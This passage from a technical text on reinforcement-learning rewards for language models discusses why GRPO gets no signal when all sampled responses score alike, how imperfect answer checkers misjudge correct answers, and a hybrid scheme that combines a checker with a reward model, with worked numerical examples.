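Even with a perfect checker, if all the responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, they get equal rewards and every advantage is zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that such a prompt gives the model no reward signal to learn from. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, eight attempts will all be correct about 43% of the time. The lack of signal is appropriate if only correctness matters, but it means the model can't learn from these prompts to prefer faster programs or sounder reasoning.

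Real checkers also make mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. One widely used checker recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers, partly because it rejected answers in an unexpected format. It could therefore give two equivalent answers different rewards, as a reward model might. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that random errors in a correct-or-incorrect reward lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches.

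Tao and colleagues combine the checker with a reward model. Responses that the checker rejects get rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, those it accepts get rewards between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$, and the reward model determines where each response falls within its range. If the ranges don't overlap, a rejected response can never get a higher reward than an accepted one. On hard-to-verify problems, this method scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. Some of the gain probably came from correct answers that the checker had rejected, because the reward model could still rank them above the wrong ones.

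When every response is correct, however, this method has the same problem described at the start of the section. It stretches the scores to fill the range, so with $\beta = 0.1$, scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 become rewards of 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, which GRPO again normalises to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If some responses are wrong, the gap between the reward ranges for correct and wrong responses limits the effect. Adding four wrong responses with rewards of 0 would give the four correct ones advantages between about 0.8 and 1.2, so training would mainly favour correct answers.
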